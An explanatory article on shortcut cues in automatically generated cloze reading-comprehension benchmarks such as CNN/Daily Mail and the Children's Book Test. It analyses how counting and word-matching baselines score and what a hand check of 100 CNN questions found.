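# Shortcut cues in cloze reading-comprehension benchmarks and what models learn from them

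## How cloze reading tests are made from news and stories

A cloze test is a text with missing words that the test-taker has to fill in. The version that researchers use for machine reading has two parts, a passage to read and a cloze question. The cloze question is a sentence with one word or name replaced by a symbol called the placeholder. The test-taker usually picks the answer from a set of candidates, most of them words or names from the passage.

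In 2015 and 2016, several research groups wrote software that automatically turns news articles and stories into cloze questions. The resulting tests were hundreds of times larger than earlier hand-written ones. Researchers trained neural networks on the questions and used the share of correct answers as a measure of reading comprehension. Later studies found that many of the same questions can be answered with simple rules that don't depend on a passage's meaning, so the share of correct answers may not measure comprehension.

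### The cloze procedure

Wilson L. Taylor introduced the cloze procedure in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing* (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026) recounts that he took the name from "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for the way people mentally complete an unfinished shape. The standard form uses a passage of about 300 words. The tester often leaves the first and last sentences whole and deletes words at a fixed interval in between, such as every fifth or seventh word. Only the original word counts as correct. The fixed interval is meant to sample all kinds of words roughly in proportion to how often they appear in the text.

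Andy Matuschak's notes on Taylor's "Cloze Procedure" quote Taylor contrasting his cloze procedure with the ordinary sentence-completion exam, in which the examiner chooses in advance which words to delete in order to test particular points of knowledge. Machine-reading tests are closer to sentence-completion exams, because their makers choose which kinds of word to delete, such as names and nouns. Language testers call this rational deletion.

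Teachers and psychologists soon used cloze to test readers as well as texts. In 1971 Carroll objected that cloze scores depend on the words right around the gap, and that people could score even on meaningless material if the grammatical cues remained. Špetla and Foltýnek found at least 16 studies of whether scores also depend on information beyond the sentence, and all but three concluded that they do. The reviewers treat cloze as a family of procedures and hold that what a given test measures depends on the choice of deletions, the answer format and the scoring. A good result for one cloze test is therefore weak evidence about another, so the automatic tests of 2015 needed to be checked separately.

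### Why researchers wanted automatic questions

The alternative was to pay people to write questions. For *MCTest*, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) hired online workers to write short stories that a seven-year-old could follow, with four multiple-choice questions each. They paid workers $2.50 per story, and the whole process cost about $4.00 per story. To limit shortcuts, they required at least two of the four questions to depend on more than one sentence of the story. For most of the collection, software also checked that if the correct answer appeared in the story, at least two wrong answers did too, so that nobody could find the answer just by looking for the only option that appeared in the text.

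MCTest has 660 stories and 2,640 questions, enough to test a finished program but far too few to train a neural network from scratch.

Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2016) pointed out in *Embracing data abundance* that software can generate a "practically unlimited amount" of cloze questions from suitable text, and they made 14,140,825 training questions from more than 10,000 books. They defined each training example as a tuple (**q**, **d**, *a*, *A*), where **q** is the question, **d** the passage, *A* the set of candidates and *a* the correct answer, a member of *A*. In the two large collections of 2015, *a* also occurs in **d**, so a program can answer by choosing a word from the passage.

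Generating questions automatically saves work, but nobody then judges what each question requires of the reader, a drawback the formal description leaves out. An MCTest worker had to think about whether a question needed one sentence or two. In an automatic collection, the kind of understanding a question requires depends on what the source text happens to contain.

### CNN/Daily Mail

In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford built the first of the large collections. They used about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, whose websites summarise each article in a few bullet points. The bullet points reword the article rather than simply copying its sentences, so someone who has understood the article should be able to recover a name deleted from a bullet point.

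1. The software takes an article as the passage, together with one of its bullet points. Here the article reports that a BBC producer, allegedly struck by the television host Jeremy Clarkson, will not press charges. Further down it names the producer as Oisin Tymon.
2. It deletes one entity (a person, place, organisation or other named thing) from the bullet point and puts the placeholder in the gap: "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says." The answer is Oisin Tymon. Each entity in a bullet point can yield a question of its own.
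3. A coreference system processes the text. Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same person or thing, and the system groups "Jeremy Clarkson" with the later "Clarkson".
4. The software replaces each name with an entity marker, an arbitrary label that all names in a group share. Clarkson becomes "ent212", the BBC "ent381" and Tymon "ent193". The question now reads "producer X will not press charges against ent212, his lawyer says", and the answer is "ent193".
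5. Every time a program loads the example, the software reshuffles the markers. Tymon may be "ent193" on one occasion and carry a different number on the next.

Steps 3 to 5 together are called anonymisation. The team also dropped articles of more than 2,000 words and any question whose answer did not appear in the passage. They used material from April 2015, the last month they collected, as the test set.

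Accounts of step 4 differ slightly. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) write in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* that a marker replaces every item in a coreference group that includes a name. Yet "his" and "he" remain in the anonymised Clarkson example, so the software evidently didn't replace at least some pronouns. A test-taker may still have to work out who "he" is, though the software has already linked the different forms of a name.

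When the coreference system makes an error, that error becomes part of the test. Hermann and colleagues show a question about the parents of a royal child in which the system failed to connect "Kate Middleton" with "The Duchess of Cambridge" and gave the two names different markers. Their network chose the marker that wasn't in the answer key, so its correct identification was scored as a mistake. Chen and colleagues accept the case for anonymisation but say it gives the task a "somewhat artificial character", since programs benefit from having the names matched for them but lose out when the matching is wrong.

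### What anonymisation is for

Hermann and colleagues wanted to test whether a program can read one document without relying on what it might already know about the world. They illustrate the problem with Daily Mail headlines such as "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X" and "Could Saccharin help beat X?". An n-gram language model, which predicts a word from the few words before it, would fill in "cancer" without seeing either article, because the newspaper often writes about beating cancer. The Clarkson question in its original form has a similar weakness, since anyone who followed the story in the news could name the producer.

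Entity markers block both routes by replacing names such as "cancer" and "Oisin Tymon" with numbers. The numbers are reshuffled, so a program cannot learn over many examples that a certain number tends to be the answer, or what it stands for. Hermann and colleagues infer that a program must therefore use the passage, and that performance on their data "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

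The first half of that inference is sound, apart from lucky guesses, but the second half does not follow, because a program can use a passage without understanding it. In the Clarkson example, the placeholder comes directly after the word "producer". In the lines of the article that Hermann and colleagues print, exactly one entity marker comes directly after "producer", and it is "ent193", the correct answer. A program could find it by comparing neighbouring words, without working out who struck whom or what pressing charges means. Anonymisation does not prevent this, because it changes only the names. Only measurement can show how often such tricks succeed across the whole collection.

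### The Children's Book Test

Hill, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook AI Research introduced the second large collection the same year, in *The Goldilocks Principle* (2015). They used 108 children's books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books. Books have no bullet points, so the questions come from the stories themselves. The software takes 21 consecutive sentences, keeps the first 20 as the passage and deletes a word from the 21st. The test-taker chooses the missing word from ten candidates. The software picks the nine wrong ones at random from words of the same type in the passage, when the passage has enough of them.

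The deleted word is a named entity, common noun, verb or preposition. Hill and colleagues separated these types because they expected the wider story to matter more for some than for others, and they tested this on 15 native English speakers. People chose the right name 52% of the time without the passage and 82% with it. For prepositions, the passage raised accuracy only from 68% to 71%. Most later work on the test therefore uses only the names and common nouns.

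The Children's Book Test leaves names unchanged. Hill and colleagues hoped to encourage programs that use background knowledge to read a text, which Hermann and colleagues wanted to exclude. A CNN question restates something the article has already reported, while a Children's Book Test question is about how the story continues, and a story can continue in more than one way.

| | CNN | Daily Mail | Children's Book Test |
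|---|---|---|---|
| Where the question comes from | Summary bullet point | Summary bullet point | Next sentence of the story |
| Training questions | 380,298 | 879,450 | 669,343 |
| Candidates per question | 26.4 on average | 26.5 on average | 10 |
| Average passage length in words | 762 | 813 | 465 |
| Names | Entity markers | Entity markers | Left in |

A year later, Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016) built a third collection, *Who did What*, taking each question from one newswire article and the passage from a separate article about the same events. It has over 200,000 questions, all about people whose names stay in the text. The researchers filtered out many questions that simple rules could answer.

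### Shortcut cues, and two questions about them

A shortcut cue is a surface pattern that predicts the answer without the understanding the test is meant to measure. The matching word "producer" is one. The sample question Hill and colleagues print contains another: "She thought that Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little." The candidates are Baxter, Cropper, Esther, course, fingers, manner, objection, opinion, right and spite. The passage had fewer than ten names, so the software filled the remaining places with common nouns. The word "Mr." leaves only Baxter and Cropper, so someone who has never seen the passage has an even chance of guessing correctly.

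A reader has to follow the story to choose between Mr. Baxter and Mr. Cropper. Baxter has warned Esther, a new teacher, that Cropper will make trouble for her. Cropper then drives her home and is charming, so Baxter is the one who exaggerated. Another popular cue, picking the name that the passage mentions most, fails here because Cropper's name occurs four times and Baxter's once. A cue that misleads on a question like this one can still matter if it is right more often than chance over the whole collection.

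A shortcut cue is a property of the data and exists whether or not any model uses it, while "shortcut learning" refers to a model's behavior. In the usual sense, described in *MiMu* (2025), a model learns a shortcut when it relies on features that work well on standard benchmarks but do not carry over to harder conditions. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is still no agreed formal definition.

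Whether a cue *can* solve a test and whether a given model *does* rely on that cue are separate questions. A researcher can answer the first without training a network, by writing the cue as a rule and scoring it on the test. If the rule succeeds, the benchmark deserves scrutiny, as *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) argues for a collection of fake news. Answering the second question requires evidence about the model itself.

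A classifier can learn a shortcut and still answer correctly when the shortcut misleads. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyses a classifier with two inputs: *Z*, which is reliable everywhere, and *S*, a shortcut whose agreement with the right answer varies between data sources. If *S* agrees with the answer in training, learning pushes the classifier towards giving it some positive weight. Suppose, for simplicity, that both inputs are either +1 or −1, and that the classifier answers with the sign of *w*<sub>Z</sub>*Z* + *w*<sub>S</sub>*S*. As long as *w*<sub>Z</sub> is larger than *w*<sub>S</sub>, the sign follows *Z* even when *S* points the wrong way, though the margin shrinks. If *w*<sub>S</sub> is larger, the misleading cue produces an error.

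Experiments on a related task, natural language inference, support this. In that task, a program judges whether one sentence, the premise, supports or contradicts another, the hypothesis. Models trained on the hypotheses alone beat chance on several datasets, so those datasets can be partly solved without the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that such a model got right and edited the rest of the input so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input could still use the edited text, even when a strong cue in the unchanged part pointed to the original label. But *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and datasets and found that some models trained on full inputs do rely on such cues, depending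 on the task and the data.

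## What counting and word-matching rules score

When Hermann and colleagues released the CNN and Daily Mail questions, they scored some simple rules on them for comparison with their neural networks. Some of the rules count names, and another compares nearby words. The rules need almost no training, so their scores directly measure how well a shortcut cue can answer the questions.

### Counting names

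The simplest rule ignores the question and picks the entity marker that occurs most often in the article. Hermann and colleagues found that it is right 33.2% of the time on the CNN test set and 25.5% on Daily Mail. Articles contain about 26 entities on average, so a random pick would be right about 4% of the time.

The "exclusive frequency" rule discards every entity that the question mentions, because a bullet point rarely names the same person twice. It then picks the most frequent of the rest. This raises the score to 39.3% on CNN and 32.8% on Daily Mail.

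When the most frequent entity is wrong, the answer is usually still one of the more frequent ones. On the CNN validation set, the answer is among the two most frequent entities in 47.7% of cases, among the top five in 70.6% and among the top ten in 85.1%. The Daily Mail figures are similar, with 68.1% for the top five.

This happens because the questions come from summaries, which only have room for the main people and places. The CNN training questions come from 90,266 articles, with about four questions per article. So on average, at most about four of an article's roughly 26 entities are answers. A program that could identify those four and guess among them would be right about a quarter of the time.

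Entities that appear in a news article's summary tend to be ones the article mentions often. *A New Entity Salience Task with Millions of Training Examples* (Dunietz and Gillick, 2014) compared 110,639 New York Times articles with summaries written by the newspaper's library staff. Only about 14% of the entities in an article appeared in its summary. A classifier that used only the number of times the article mentioned each entity predicted which ones would appear with an F1 score of 54.1, compared with 46.2 for a rule that chose every entity in the first sentence. F1 is a measure out of 100 that penalises both wrong picks and missed ones.

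Nenkova, Vanderwende and McKeown (2006), in *A Compositional Context Sensitive Multi-document Summarizer*, had found the same pattern for words in general. They used 30 sets of about ten news articles, with four human summaries for each set. About 95% of the five most frequent content words in each set appeared in at least one of its summaries. Words that all four summarisers used occurred in the articles 31 times on average, while words that none used occurred about twice.

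The pattern also holds outside news. Zeldes and Lin (2025), in *What makes an entity salient in discourse?*, collected five summaries for each of more than 250 English texts, from travel guides to courtroom transcripts. On average, entities mentioned once appeared in 0.13 of the five summaries, while those mentioned eight or more times appeared in nearly three. The spread of an entity's mentions across the text predicted how many summaries included it even better than the number of mentions did.

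Anonymisation makes counting easier because it gives "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson" the same marker, so the program only has to tally markers. Counting does use the passage, as Hermann and colleagues intended, but only minimally.

### Matching nearby words

The word-distance rule looks for a place in the passage where the words around a candidate are roughly the same as those around the placeholder in the question.

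1. Take one occurrence of a candidate and lay the question over the passage so that the placeholder falls on that occurrence.
2. For every other word in the question, find the nearest occurrence of the same word in the passage. Count how many places it is from where the question would put it.
3. If the distance is more than 8, or the word doesn't occur in the passage, count it as 8.
4. Add up the distances.
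5. Do this for every occurrence of every candidate, and choose the candidate with the lowest total.

The total for a candidate at position *k* is Σ<sub>i</sub> min(8, min<sub>j</sub> |*k* + *i* − *j*|). Here *i* is a question word's distance from the placeholder, negative if the word comes before it, and *j* runs over the positions of the same word in the passage. Hermann and colleagues also counted two expressions as the same word if the coreference system had linked them. The cap of 8 is the only number they tuned, and it prevents one missing word from determining the result.

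An invented passage reads, "ent1 called ent2 on Monday. ent1 said ent3 had sold the old boat to ent4." The question is "X sold the boat to ent4," where X is the placeholder. Ignoring punctuation, "ent3" is word 8 of the passage. If X is aligned with "ent3", the question's "sold" falls at word 9. The passage has "sold" at word 10, so the distance for that word is 1. The table shows the distances for every possible position of X.

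| Placeholder on | sold | the | boat | to | ent4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ent3 (word 8) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| ent1 (word 6) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| ent4 (word 15) | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 27 |
| ent2 (word 3) | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 33 |
| ent1 (word 1) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 40 |

The word-matching rule correctly chooses ent3, while the counting rule would have chosen ent1, the only entity with two mentions. If "had sold" is changed to "never sold", the other words stay in place and every total stays the same, so the word-matching rule still chooses ent3, although in the changed passage ent3 never sold the boat.

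This rule correctly answers 50.9% of CNN test questions and 55.5% of Daily Mail ones. That surprised Hermann and colleagues, who had expected more from their frame-semantic baseline, which scored 40.2% on CNN and 35.5% on Daily Mail. That baseline uses a parser, a program that works out who did what to whom. From "Kim loves Suse", the parser extracts a triple of Kim, the verb and Suse, which then answers the question "X loves Suse". If no triple matches exactly, the system tries looser matches, such as the same verb with a different object or with the two names swapped.

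The parser contributes little even to these scores. When none of its patterns match, the system falls back on the exclusive frequency rule, which scores 39.3% and 32.8% without any parsing. On the CNN validation set, the full system scored slightly lower than that rule, at 36.3% against 36.6%.

Hermann and colleagues attribute the parser's weak results to the many relations it missed, partly because of the bullet points' clipped language, and to its difficulty combining several sentences, which they say most of the questions require. Chen and colleagues also blame the parser's poor coverage. They doubt that the baseline represents what conventional language software can do, and their own feature-based classifier scored far higher. The comparison is therefore a poor test of whether analysing sentences helps. It is better evidence about the word-distance rule, which answered half the CNN questions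 by aligning the question with one spot in the article. A single matching phrase can be enough to find the answer even if the question logically requires several sentences.

The rule works because the bullet points reuse the article's words. In an example from Hermann and colleagues, the question is "Tom Hanks is friends with X's manager, Scooter Brown", and the article says that Hanks "is good friends with Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson". The rule finds Jepson because the shared words lie close to her name, while the parser extracted neither the friendship nor the management relation from the question. Hermann and colleagues expected the rule to do much worse on ordinary questions than on cloze questions.

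Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) measured this overlap in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* Only about 17% of the words in CNN and Daily Mail summaries are missing from the article, compared with 36% for the one-sentence BBC summaries they collected. But about 54% of the pairs of neighbouring words in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries are new. These bullet-point summaries mostly keep the article's words but rearrange them, which suits a rule that allows words to be a few places off.

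Their figures also suggest that the rule does better on Daily Mail because the overlap between summary and article is more concentrated there, even though the summaries on both websites have about the same share of new words. On ROUGE-1, a score out of 100 for shared words, the best selection of article sentences reaches 55 on Daily Mail and 50 on CNN. The opening sentences alone reach 41 on Daily Mail and 29 on CNN.

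### A network limited to five-word windows

Hill and colleagues tested how well such local matching works when a network learns which words matter. For every mention of a candidate, their window memory network stores the candidate and the two words on each side. It likewise reduces the question to the placeholder and the two words on each side.

The network turns each window into a vector, a list of numbers, and compares it with the vector for the question. A word's contribution depends on its position in the window. The network scores a candidate by adding up the scores of all the windows around it. Training pushes the score of the best-scoring window around the correct answer above those of windows around other candidates. Hill and colleagues call this self-supervision because nobody has to mark which part of the article contains the answer.

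The window network answered 66.8% of CNN test questions correctly. Hermann and colleagues' best network, the Impatient Reader, had scored 63.8% using the whole article and question. Chen and colleagues take the result as a sign of how much of the task "can be done by very local context matching". With the same input but no self-supervision, the window network scored only 60.6%, so the training method also matters.

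Counting cues improve the window network too. Removing candidates that the question already mentions raised a single network's score from 66.8% to 68.4%. Hill and colleagues also combined 11 such networks into an ensemble, and the same step raised its score from 68.4% to 69.4%.

The Clarkson question shows why the exclusion step can help. Its window is "producer X will not". The article contains "struck by ent212 will not", where ent212 is Clarkson, so two words match in the right places. The window around the producer's marker matches only on "producer". A plain count of matches would therefore choose Clarkson instead of the producer, but the exclusion step removes Clarkson because the question already names him.

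Adding up the scores of all a candidate's windows also raises accuracy. When Hill and colleagues scored each candidate by its best window alone, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 62.0%. They explain that adding lets every mention contribute some information, but it may also simply reward candidates with more mentions. *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (2016) acknowledges that a similar sum in another network "inherently favours frequently occurring tokens".

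Later designers adopted the idea of windows. *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016) cut each article into 19-word windows around the entities for its CNN and Daily Mail experiments.

### The same rules on the Children's Book Test

On the Children's Book Test, scores depend heavily on which kind of word is missing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Hill and colleagues report. Each question has ten candidates, so random guessing would score 10%.

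| | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent candidate in the passage | 33.5 | 28.1 | 28.5 | 27.5 |
| Word-distance rule | 39.8 | 36.4 | 38.0 | 23.7 |
| n-gram language model | 39.0 | 54.4 | 77.8 | 76.8 |
| Window memory network | 66.6 | 63.0 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| People, question only | 52.0 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 67.6 |
| People, passage and question | 81.6 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 70.8 |

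For names, the counting rule scores 33.5% in the stories and 33.2% on CNN. But that is about three times the chance score in the stories and about eight times on CNN, so frequency is a much weaker cue in the stories. The word-distance rule also does worse on names in the stories than on CNN, despite having far fewer candidates. This fits the word-overlap explanation, because the next sentence of a story doesn't restate what came before.

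The n-gram model has no access to the passage. It learned from the training books which words tend to occur together in sequences of up to five words. It scores 76.8% on prepositions, compared with 70.8% for people who have read the passage. On verbs it beats people who see only the question, but not those who also have the passage.

Hill and colleagues suggest that several prepositions may fit a gap and that people sometimes prefer a rarer one than the author used. For verbs, they think the models may be better attuned to children's books, while people are misled by their wider knowledge of the language. The human scores come from only 15 people and a tenth of the questions, so small differences mean little. Still, even people gain little from the passage when the missing word is a preposition, so a high score on prepositions is no evidence that a program has understood the story.

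For names, by contrast, people rely on the passage, and the n-gram model gets only 39.0%. When Hill and colleagues combined the model with word counts from the passage, its score on names rose to 43.9%, while its score on prepositions fell to 67.9%. The window network scores 66.6% on names, still 15 points below people who have the passage. Replacing the candidates with anonymous labels lowered that score to 58.1%, so most of the network's success doesn't depend on knowing the names themselves.

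### From a rule's score to a trained network

A rule's score shows how much of a test a program can answer from the cue alone. The word-distance rule answers 50.9% of the CNN questions correctly, some by luck, so a program can get half the test right without understanding what happened. The rule is also a stronger baseline than chance for judging other scores. The Impatient Reader scores 63.8%, which is far above the chance score of 4% but only 13 points above the word-distance rule. Some of the questions that the rule gets wrong may not require understanding either, since a better rule might answer them.

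Hermann and colleagues also trained a "Uniform Reader", which weights every position in the passage equally. Their two best networks instead use attention, which gives more weight to the parts of the passage that match the question. The Uniform Reader scored 39.4% on CNN, almost the same as the exclusive frequency rule's 39.3%, so it may have learned to count names. But similar scores don't show that a trained network uses the same cue as a rule, because the two could be right about different questions, and Hermann and colleagues report only the totals.

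*Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* provides more direct evidence about the network. Its accuracy drops sharply as the correct answer becomes less frequent in the article relative to the other candidates. This would be expected if the network relied on frequency, but a program that understood the article might also do worse on these questions, because fewer mentions of an entity give it fewer places to learn about that entity. Separating the two explanations would require changing how often an entity occurs without changing what the article says about it.

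## What a feature classifier and a hand check of CNN questions found

Chen and colleagues trained a classifier that combines several cues, such as name counts and word matches, to test how well such cues can answer the CNN and Daily Mail questions. They also read 100 of the CNN questions and judged what answering each one requires.

### A classifier built from eight features

For every candidate, the software computes eight kinds of feature:

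1. Whether the candidate occurs in the passage.
2. Whether it occurs in the question.
3. How often it occurs in the passage.
4. Where in the passage it first occurs.
5. Whether the one or two words on either side of the placeholder also stand next to the candidate somewhere in the passage. This is the n-gram match.
6. How far the question's words are from the candidate on average, once the placeholder is laid over it. This resembles the word-distance rule but ignores very common words.
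7. Whether the candidate shares a sentence with a verb or another entity from the question.
8. Whether the candidate has the same grammatical link to the same word as the placeholder does. If X is the subject of "sold" in the question, the software checks whether the candidate is the subject of "sold" in the passage.

The goal of training is to find weights *θ* that rank the correct answer *a* first, so that *θ* · *f*(*a*) > *θ* · *f*(*e*) for every other candidate *e*, where *f*(*e*) is the list of feature values for *e*. Chen and colleagues instead used LambdaMART, a ranking method that replaces the weighted sum with many small decision trees. The trees let features interact, so a high count can matter less for a candidate that already appears in the question.

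None of the features represents what a word means. If the question has "sold" and the passage has "auctioned", the classifier finds no match. The grammatical feature also requires identical words.

The classifier still answered 67.9% of the CNN test questions correctly. The Impatient Reader had scored 63.8%, and the window network of Hill and colleagues 66.8% without its exclusion step. On Daily Mail the classifier scored 68.3%, just below the 69.0% of the Attentive Reader, Hermann and colleagues' other attention network.

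Networks of much the same design could do better than those early ones. Chen and colleagues built one, later known as the Stanford Reader, that closely follows the Attentive Reader. It scored 72.7% on CNN, almost ten points more than the original. They thought only one of their changes, a simpler way of computing attention, was important. In a talk that August, they added, with a smiley, that they might just have tuned the network better. On CNN, the classifier therefore beat the networks of 2015 but not the Stanford Reader.

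Renumbering the entity markers in order of first appearance raised the network's score to 73.6%. Chen and colleagues found that this also made training faster. It may also have helped because the numbers now indicate which entities the article mentions early, and position is one of the classifier's cues.

### What removing one feature shows

To see which features matter, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured accuracy on the CNN development set. (Hermann and colleagues call the same 3,924 questions the validation set.)

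| Feature removed | Accuracy (%) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | |
| Occurs in the passage | 67.1 | 0.0 |
| Occurs in the question | 67.0 | 0.1 |
| Frequency | 63.7 | 3.4 |
| First position | 65.9 | 1.2 |
| n-gram match | 60.5 | 6.6 |
| Word distance | 65.4 | 1.7 |
| Shared sentence | 66.0 | 1.1 |
| Grammatical link | 65.6 | 1.5 |

The n-gram match matters most, followed by frequency. The first feature makes no difference because every candidate occurs in the passage.

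The other features can be strong cues even if removing them lowers the classifier's accuracy only slightly. The word-distance rule on its own answers 50.5% of these questions, but removing word distance from the classifier lowers its accuracy by only 1.7 points. Discarding entities that the question mentions raises the counting rule's accuracy from 30.5% to 36.6%, but removing the feature that marks those entities lowers the classifier's accuracy by 0.1 points.

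The features overlap. When a candidate has the same neighbouring words as the placeholder, its word distance is usually short too, and it often appears in the same sentence as the question's verb. If one of these features is removed, the others still favour the same candidate. If two features were identical, removing either one would not lower accuracy, even if removing both would lower it sharply.

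The drops in the table add up to only 15.6 points, while the full classifier scores about 63 points above a random pick. Most of that advantage therefore seems to come from information that more than one feature supplies. Measuring a cue's full contribution would require removing groups of related features together or training on each feature alone, and Chen and colleagues report neither. The order of the smaller drops is also uncertain, because each accuracy score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

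### One hundred questions sorted by hand

For the hand check, Chen and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the CNN development set and sorted them into six categories.

- **Exact match:** the words nearest the placeholder also surround an entity marker in the passage.
- **Paraphrase:** exactly one sentence of the passage says the same thing in other words.
- **Partial clue:** no sentence matches fully, but some shared words or ideas point to the answer.
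- **Multiple sentences:** the answer depends on more than one sentence.
- **Coreference error:** the software has mislabelled the answer or another key name.
- **Ambiguous or very hard:** the authors think people could not answer with confidence.

If a question fitted several categories, it went into the earliest one on this list. The table gives a shortened version of Chen and colleagues' example for each category, with X as the placeholder.

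| Category | Question | Passage | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "it's clear entity0 is leaning toward X, says an expert" | "it's clear entity0 is leaning toward entity60" | entity60 |
| Paraphrase | "X says he understands why entity0 won't play at his tournament" | entity3 says entity0 called to say "he wouldn't be playing here" | entity3 |
| Partial clue | "a tv movie based on entity2's book X" | "entity2 professed that his entity11 is not a religious book" | entity11 |
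| Multiple sentences | "he's doing a his-and-her duet all by himself, entity6 said of X" | entity6 introduces entity17, then says the words about the duet | entity17 |
| Coreference error | "rapper X 'disgusted,' cancels upcoming show for entity280" | "hip-hop star entity246" is cancelling "an upcoming show for the entity249" | entity246 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | "pilot error and snow were reasons stated for X plane crash" | "a small aircraft carrying entity5, entity6 and entity7" crashed | entity5 |

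They then checked how many questions in each category their two systems had answered correctly.

| Category | Questions | Classifier correct | Network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Paraphrase | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Partial clue | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Multiple sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coreference error | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 66 | 74 |

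The network correctly answered seven more paraphrase questions and three more partial-clue questions than the classifier, but one fewer in each of the last two categories. Chen and colleagues conclude that neural networks are better at recognising when two differently worded phrases match, which is plausible because the classifier can only match identical words.

The classifier answered 32 of the 41 paraphrase questions without any information about synonyms. For most questions in this category, a program can find the answer without recognising the paraphrase, because enough words match or the correct name appears often enough. The network could do better than the classifier only on the other nine, and doing so would not settle whether it comprehends the text.

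Seven questions are also a small basis for the conclusion. If the network got every paraphrase question right that the classifier did, the two systems differ on seven questions, all in the network's favour. Two equally good systems would produce a split that uneven about once in 64 times. If the classifier instead solved both of the questions that the network missed, the split is nine to two, which would happen by chance about once in 15 times. The network's overall advantage is much more certain, since it leads by almost six points on the 3,198 test questions.

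### How many questions need several sentences

Chen and colleagues had expected more than two questions to require several sentences. Hermann and colleagues had written that "the majority of queries" do, but they gave no count and described no labelling, so the basis for the remark is unclear. Chen and colleagues' figure comes from a small count that relies on their own judgment.

For 2 out of 100 in a random sample, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 7% for the full set. Sampling error therefore cannot explain the gap between 2% and a majority.

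Hermann and colleagues may have been thinking of what it takes to justify an answer, though, while the categories of Chen and colleagues mostly describe what it takes to find one. In the Clarkson question, a reader has to combine two sentences of the article to be sure that Tymon is the answer. But matching the word "producer" is enough to find him, so the hand check might have counted this question as an exact match.

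Assigning each question to the earliest category it fits also lowers the count of questions that need several sentences. A question that has a matching phrase but also needs a second sentence counts as an exact match. Some of the 19 partial-clue questions and some of the 25 in the last two categories may also need several sentences for a full justification.

Even so, the majority claim is hard to defend. The 41 paraphrase questions need only one sentence by definition, and 13 more are exact matches. For most of the sample to need several sentences, all 46 remaining questions and at least five of the exact matches would have to need them.

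The duet question, which does need several sentences, also has a shortcut. It repeats the quotation almost word for word, so a program can find the quotation by matching words. The nearest marker before the quotation that the question doesn't already mention is entity17, the correct answer, so a program could choose it without working out who "he" is.

### Noise from coreference errors and ambiguous questions

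Eight of the 100 questions (95% interval about 4% to 15%) contain a coreference error serious enough to affect the answer or a key name. In the rapper example, the question and the passage both refer to a group called the SAEs, but the software gave it two different markers, so a test-taker can't tell that the cancelled show in the question is the one in the article.

Chen and colleagues overstate the case when they treat these questions as basically "not answerable". The words "upcoming show" still appear close to entity246, which makes the rapper easy to guess. The classifier got four of the eight right and the network got three, far more than random picks would get.

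Seventeen questions are ambiguous or very hard. In the plane-crash example, the article lists several people on board, and nothing in the printed lines shows whose name belongs in the gap. A reader who could see the real names might know from general knowledge which passenger the crash is known for.

Hermann and colleagues describe ambiguous questions as fairly common and give an example about a car bomb "near police vehicle in X". The article mentions a city, a province and a country, and all three fit after "in", but the answer key accepts only the city. Their network chose the province, a reasonable answer that was counted as a mistake.

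### The predicted ceiling and later scores

The last two categories made up 25% of the questions, and Chen and colleagues concluded that these would keep accuracy from rising "much above 75%", apart from lucky guesses. Their network had already answered 70 of the other 75 questions correctly, so they saw little room for more sophisticated language understanding to improve the score.

The 75% ceiling is an estimate from 100 questions. The 95% interval for the share of problem questions runs from about 18% to 34%, which puts the ceiling between 66% and 82%. Correct guesses raise the achievable score further. The classifier got six of the 25 problem questions right and the network four, so a system that answered the other 75 perfectly and did as well as either on these 25 would score about 80%. An ensemble of five of the paper's networks had already reached 77.6% on the test set.

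The labels are also uncertain. Chen and colleagues sorted the questions themselves and don't report how often two people agreed on a category. Telling a partial clue from an ambiguous question takes judgment, and with only 100 questions, each one moved between those categories would shift the ceiling by one percentage point. Chen and colleagues did publish the file names and labels of all the questions, so other researchers can check them.

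Human accuracy on CNN would have been a useful comparison. *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension* (Dhingra, Liu and colleagues, 2016) lists human scores from earlier work for the Children's Book Test and Who did What, but none for CNN.

For a while, scores levelled off roughly where Chen and colleagues had predicted. *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported 74.4% on the CNN test set and cited Chen and colleagues as showing that anonymisation was less effective than expected. Dhingra and colleagues' network scored 77.9%, but its lead over the next best system could have been chance (*p* = 0.319).

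*Linguistic Knowledge as Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) gave that network explicit links between mentions of the same entity, which raised its score to 78.6%. The paper calls the gain impressive because earlier work had placed the upper bound so close. The links joined only identical markers, so they could not fix cases where the software had given one person two markers.

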